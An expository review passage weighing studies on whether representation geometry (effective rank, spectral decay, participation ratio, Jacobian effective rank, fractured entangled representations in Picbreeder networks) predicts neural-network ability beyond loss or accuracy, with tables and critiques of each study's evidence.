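Most of these findings are compatible, because effective rank can go through the same phases in every training run and still be useless for choosing between finished models. Similarly, children get taller and read better as they grow up, but height is a poor way to find the best reader in a class.

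The papers disagree about whether effective rank measures something about ability that the loss doesn't. Kulkarni and colleagues have the strongest evidence, because they varied the training settings deliberately and compared rank directly with loss. Their paper reverses the earlier findings on phases by associating memorization with low rank, whereas Li and colleagues found that memorization increased while the rank was rising. This error doesn't affect Kulkarni and colleagues' own measurements.

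Their models were very small, however, and the result may not hold at larger sizes. When they analyzed each size separately and adjusted for training settings, they found a significant correlation between rank and loss (−0.48) only in the largest models, which had 75 million parameters. There were just 18 models of each size, so this could be chance, but the link might also get stronger in models of the size that Li and colleagues studied.

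### Different spectra at the same loss

Comparing models with equal loss is a more direct way to test whether a spectrum contains information that the loss does not. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, trained language models to the same loss with batches of about 65,000 to 2.1 million tokens, tuning the learning rate for each batch size so that poor tuning would not explain any differences. The models' representations still had clearly different spectra. Three runs with the same batch size but different random starting points had almost identical spectra, so the differences came from the batch size.

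The spectrum early in training also predicted how efficiently a model would learn. Within each model design, models whose spectrum decayed more slowly in the tail tended to need fewer tokens to reach the target loss. For the 12-layer models, the tail was directions 100 to 200. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for these models and 0.95 for larger ones with up to 3.57 billion parameters.

Each correlation is based on only four to six batch sizes. With four, a random order would be exactly right one time in 24, so the evidence comes mainly from agreement across many designs. The correlation also varies by layer and over the course of training. In the larger models, only the deepest layer gave a strong positive correlation in every design tested. In some 12-layer designs the correlation was negative at first, and in others it faded after about 20% of training.

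These results seem to conflict with those of Kulkarni and colleagues, who found that batch size hardly affected the effective rank of representations. But the directions in the tail of the spectrum have little variance, so their decay rate can change without changing the effective rank much. The studies also used different optimizers. Liu, Paquette and Sous mostly used Muon, and batch size affected the spectrum less when they tried Adam, which is related to the optimizer Kulkarni and colleagues used.

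This is good evidence that training loss doesn't determine a model's representations. It doesn't show that the differences affect what the model can do, because the researchers predicted the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss, not task performance. The correlations alone also don't establish that the spectrum predicts better than the loss at the same early point, which a developer would already know.

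### Adding geometry to loss

Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) did measure performance on tasks in *Beyond Perplexity*, a study of low-rank pre-training, which saves memory by restricting a model's weights, or the updates to them, to a limited number of directions. They trained models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters using five low-rank methods and ordinary training, then tested them on 11 tasks without fine-tuning. The averages below are for the largest models.

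| Training method | Perplexity | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Fira | 17.4 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary training | 19.4 | 42.0 |
| CoLA | 19.6 | 43.4 |
| GaLore | 19.9 | 41.7 |
| SLTrain | 20.6 | 42.8 |
| ReLoRA | 30.0 | 39.2 |

Fira has the lowest perplexity, but CoLA has the highest average score. CoLA leads Fira by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance because the standard error of the gap between two averages is about 0.8 points. Only ReLoRA, which also has by far the highest perplexity, scores clearly below all the others.

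The researchers then tried to predict average task scores for 90 saved copies, using loss, eight geometric measures, or both. They fitted each formula to two model sizes and tested it on the third.

| Predictor | Correlation with true scores |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.873 |
| Eight geometric measures | 0.498 |
| Loss and geometric measures | 0.913 |

The geometric measures alone predicted task scores much less accurately than loss did, but adding them to loss improved the prediction slightly. The improvement may be exaggerated, because Shivagunde and colleagues used the same task scores to choose the eight measures, keeping those with a consistent relationship to the scores at all three model sizes. They also trained only one model for each method and size.

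Effective rank contributed little to this result. The eight measures did not include the effective rank of the weights, and the effective rank of the weight updates correlated with task scores at 0.30, 0.70 and 0.18 for the three model sizes. The measure that correlated most strongly was how much the loss rises along a straight line between two successive saved copies of the model. This increase shrinks during training while task scores rise, so the correlation may partly reflect how long a model has trained. The next two strongest measures compare a model's representations with those of an ordinarily trained model of the same size, so a developer who uses low-rank training to save memory would have to train that second model as well.

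## Image networks with similar outputs and different internals

Two language models with the same loss can have different representations, but it is hard to tell what the differences mean because nobody can check how a large model responds to every possible text. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single picture and are small enough to inspect completely. It compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture and finds that their internals are very different.

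### Two ways to draw a skull

Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could show its activity as a picture too.

One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more favorites from 15 pictures, and the site produced the next 15 by randomly changing the networks that had generated the favorites. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons or connections. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had published, and they often had no particular target in mind. They found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

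Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train networks to draw the same three pictures. They rewrote each Picbreeder network in regular layers without changing what it computed, gave a network with the same layout random weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps. The trained networks drew pictures that looked identical to the originals. (With the skull network's original, irregular layout, gradient descent failed in all three attempts.)

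In the Picbreeder skull network, the early layers produce a left-right symmetric pattern, and later layers build on it. Separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained skull network, symmetry appears only in the final output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. The trained butterfly network computes the left and right wings separately.

The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder skull network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing a weight almost always broke the symmetry and distorted the picture.

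### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues propose that training a network toward a fixed objective tends to produce what they call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network has several separate mechanisms for something that one mechanism could do. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other, as when neurons that change a person's hair color in a generated image also change the leaves in the background.

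A simple example shows what fracture does. Suppose a network has to draw a strip that gets brighter toward both ends, where x is the position to the right of the center and is negative on the left. It could compute either of these:

brightness = w × |x|

brightness = a × max(x, 0) + b × max(−x, 0)

If a and b both equal w, the two strips are identical. But raising w by 10% brightens both ends, while raising a by 10% brightens only the right end. If we fine-tuned the networks on new examples from the right half alone, the first network would apply what it learned to both halves, and the second would apply it only to the right half.

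No score on the output could reveal this difference, because a skull network's picture is its output for every pixel, and two networks with the same picture get the same score. Language models with equal loss, by contrast, can still differ on individual texts. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point in causal terms, explaining that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ when someone intervenes.

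A compact network isn't necessarily well organized in this sense either. Kumar and colleagues note that the shortest encoding of a skull might have no separate control for its jaw. A measure of simplicity such as the LLC might therefore also miss the difference in organization.

### How strong the evidence is

The detailed comparison covers only three pictures, which the researchers chose from Picbreeder's notable successes. An earlier study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune found that well-organized networks were common on the site, so the three are probably not flukes. But the researchers judged these networks' organization by eye and had no numerical measure of fracture. They say they selected the weight changes in their figures to show both methods at their best, and they published all the others.

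A numerical measure might eventually replace some of this judgment. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up motivated by the regular patterns inside Picbreeder networks, proposes adding a learned term to the training loss to model and encourage such regularity.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained networks are well organized in combinations of neurons rather than in single ones. They displayed the directions in which each layer's activity varied most. The trained skull network looked slightly more orderly this way, but still far less orderly than the Picbreeder one. They saw the same contrast when they changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the activity is divided into neurons. The disorder also remained in networks trained with ordinary rectifiers instead of Picbreeder's mixture of neuron types.

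The cause of the difference is less clear. The Picbreeder networks grew from small ones, and the people who selected them mostly had no fixed target. In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary method with a Picbreeder image as the target, and the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent.

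Training a network on one skull also gives it little pressure to learn that skulls in general are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might make the representation more unified, and leave this experiment to future work. They also don't report fine-tuning the paired networks on a new picture, which would test directly whether the Picbreeder networks learn better.

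For large models, the evidence of fracture is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three tries out of three, but got the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 could do both. Kumar and colleagues say that GPT-4 may have learned one general way of adding, or separate methods that now all work. If a failure counts as evidence of fracture but a success doesn't count against it, answers alone can't show whether a model is fractured.

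Studies of models' internals are more relevant. Researchers found that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, such as one that applied only when three particular squares were involved. A narrow rule isn't necessarily a flaw, though. Picbreeder provided a well-organized network for the skull image, but nobody has a well-organized large model to use for the same kind of comparison.

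### Predicting failure on new classes

A large network has too many neurons to inspect by eye, so a practical test would need a numerical measure. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for measures that use only familiar images but predict how well a network will do on unfamiliar ones.

They took the representations just before the final classifier. All the images of one class, such as cats, form a cloud of points, and three numbers describe these clouds:

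- Effective dimension is roughly how many directions a cloud spreads in.
- Effective radius is how widely it spreads compared with the distance to its center.
- Utility runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has squeezed the clouds more than helps to separate them.

The calculation gives more weight to the points that matter most for drawing a boundary between classes. The three numbers determine how easy the classes are to separate:

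N = P × D / (U × (1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension, R the radius and U the utility. N is the number of randomly chosen directions needed for at least an even chance of separating the classes with a flat boundary. For two classes with a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, N falls from about 11 to about 9 when the effective dimension falls from 10 to 8. The familiar classes are therefore easier to separate when their clouds have a lower effective dimension.

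The opposite was true for new classes. Chou and colleagues trained five kinds of network, some in several sizes, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. For each design and optimizer, they tried 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with three random starting points each. All the networks had over 99% accuracy on the training images and 88% to 95% on new images of the same classes. They then froze the networks and used linear probes to test them on other classes, from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

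Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 performed very differently on the new classes. Networks with higher effective dimension and utility consistently did better, while CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted the results only weakly and inconsistently. Chou and colleagues think networks with flat clouds have specialized too much. For example, a network that only has to recognize cars can discard the differences between car models, which a later task may require.

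Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs was the best predictor of performance on the same photographs with added noise, fog or blur-like distortions, so these measures are not a general test of robustness. Untrained networks also have a very high effective dimension but generalize badly, so the comparison makes sense only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

### Twenty pairs of public networks

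Chou and colleagues next tried their measures on 20 network designs for which the software library PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. The researchers predicted which set would do better on nine other datasets, from flowers to skin lesions, but only when effective dimension and utility both clearly favored the same set.

| Network | Weights | ImageNet accuracy | Effective dimension | Accuracy on car models |
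|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y (1.6GF) | Older | 78.0% | 11.1 | 53.9% |
| RegNet Y (1.6GF) | Newer | 80.9% | 8.6 | 40.6% |
| Wide ResNet | Older | 78.5% | 9.2 | 42.3% |
| Wide ResNet | Newer | 81.6% | 10.6 | 47.5% |
| Vision transformer H | Older | 85.7% | 9.9 | 85.5% |
| Vision transformer H | Newer | 88.6% | 8.3 | 88.9% |

The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, though that figure seems to cover all 20 designs, not just those with a prediction.

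But choosing by accuracy was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance, so it is a weak baseline. Always choosing the older weights, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%. The geometric rule was right in seven more, all from Wide ResNet, the only design for which it chose the newer weights.

The 126 comparisons are also far from independent, because 8 of the 14 designs belong to the RegNet family. On the three vision transformers, the rule was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons. Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were right 62% to 76% of the time, so the result isn't specific to effective dimension and utility. The CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence that geometric measures provide information that accuracy doesn't, since they compare many networks whose training differed in known ways.

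The advantage also depends on freezing the network. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on flowers and cars, the older and newer versions ended up with similar accuracy, although the older ones sometimes learned faster at first.

### Predicting accuracy and adding to it

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, asks a different question: whether geometry correlates with accuracy itself. This study measures effective dimension across the whole cloud of images, without dividing it into classes. If λ(i) is the variance along direction i, the formula is

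effective dimension = (Σ λ(i))² / Σ λ(i)²

This quantity, also called the participation ratio, is similar to effective rank but gives more weight to the largest directions. For the earlier cloud with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the participation ratio is 1.9 and the effective rank is 2.6.

Across 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, Yadav found a correlation of 0.50 between the final layer's effective dimension and accuracy, which rose to 0.67 after adjusting for the number of parameters. Like effective rank, effective dimension requires no labels, so it could be useful where labeled images are scarce. But Yadav adjusted only for network size and didn't compare networks with equal accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that effective dimension adds information for a developer who already knows a network's accuracy.

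A measure could also add information by predicting the outcome of training early. Yadav reports that, in 11 networks trained on CIFAR-10, effective dimension began to predict final accuracy at around epoch 20 of 50, sooner than accuracy during training did. The result needs to be replicated because the networks were few and very different in design.

Yadav also tried to show that effective dimension affects accuracy. Adding random noise to the last layer of a ResNet18 raised its effective dimension from 9.8 to 229 and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Across three networks and several noise levels, the change in dimension and the change in accuracy had a correlation of −0.94. Stronger noise spreads the points in more directions but also hides the information in them, so this correlation doesn't show that the higher dimension lowered accuracy. Across the 52 classifiers, by contrast,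 higher dimension went with higher accuracy.

In the reverse experiment, Yadav kept only the directions with the most variance. About 15 directions held 95% of the variance, and keeping only those lowered the effective dimension by about 1 and left accuracy almost unchanged. This shows that effective dimension can change with little effect on accuracy, although Yadav presents it as further evidence of causation. In ResNet18, accuracy held with nine directions and fell by 3 points with eight, possibly because the averages of ten classes span nine directions.

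The direction of the relationship also varies between kinds of model. In eight language models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, lower effective dimension went with higher accuracy (correlation −0.96). A developer who doesn't know which direction applies to a new kind of network can't tell whether a high effective dimension is good or bad.

### Which shape is where

An image network may recognize everything in a picture and still miss how the parts fit together. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) tested 26 public image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a representation, on compositional binding, the ability to capture how parts fit together. They used each encoder's representations to match a picture of simple shapes, such as a circle to the left of a square, to another picture with the same arrangement. The matching pictures had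 no colors in common, and the wrong options contained the same shapes in other positions.

Binding accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how evenly the representations of ordinary photographs spread over all directions. Its correlation was 0.10 with the participation ratio and 0.11 with a measure of how much variance lies outside the direction that has the most. The correlation with the spread among each image's nearest neighbors was only 0.02.

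They then measured how an encoder responds to small changes in its input. For a small change δ to the pixels of an image x,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J × δ

where f is the encoder and J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each output number changes with each pixel. The singular values of J, written σ(i), give the strength of the response along independent directions of input change. Chung and Kim summarize them as

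Jacobian effective rank = (Σ σ(i))² / Σ σ(i)²

If one of four directions has a strength of 10 and the other three each have a strength of 1, the result is 1.6, because the encoder responds mainly to one kind of change. The full Jacobian was too large to compute, so the researchers estimated its largest singular values from 32 directions.

| Encoder | Participation ratio (share of maximum) | Jacobian effective rank | Binding accuracy |
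|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.11 | 28.8 | 44.6% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 0.22 | 24.2 | 30.2% |
| MoCo v3 | 0.11 | 16.3 | 22.4% |
| MAE, ViT-B | 0.00 | 27.9 | 18.2% |
| EVA-CLIP, ViT-L | 0.10 | 18.1 | 9.0% |

Across all 26 encoders, Jacobian effective rank had a correlation of 0.69 with binding accuracy, or 0.54 after adjustment for parameter count. Randomly initialized versions of the same encoders showed no such correlation, so architecture alone doesn't explain it.

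However, the three encoders with the best binding accuracy, which also have the three highest Jacobian effective ranks, are the only three built on ResNet-50. Leaving them out of the published results lowers the correlation between rank and accuracy to about 0.46. Training reduced every encoder's rank from its value at random initialization, so a high rank by itself does not indicate ability.

Chung and Kim attribute the differences to the training objectives. Barlow Twins, for example, trains an encoder on altered copies of the same image and penalizes it when different output numbers carry the same information. This encourages the encoder to respond to many kinds of change. Training an encoder to match images with captions does less to preserve differences that captions rarely mention.

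A second experiment tests whether Jacobian effective rank helps predict results beyond what ImageNet accuracy already predicts. It uses 13 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and 7,511 questions in which a correct caption competes with a slightly altered one. Jacobian effective rank and ImageNet accuracy predicted the results about equally well, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.67. After adjustment for ImageNet accuracy and model design, the correlation for Jacobian effective rank was 0.70. The correlation for ImageNet accuracy, adjusted for Jacobian effective rank and design, was 0.34 and not statistically significant. With only 13 related models, this is modest evidence that Jacobian effective rank adds information that accuracy lacks.

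Chou and colleagues measured the cloud of representations for each class and predicted a different ability, so these findings don't contradict theirs. Chung and Kim say that the overall spread of representations remains informative for tasks such as classification.

The Jacobian measure wouldn't distinguish the two skull networks, because networks that compute the same function respond identically to every change in their input and so have the same Jacobians. To detect fracture, researchers would have to apply the measure to the inner layers, or study how changes in the weights alter the picture, as Kumar and colleagues did by eye.
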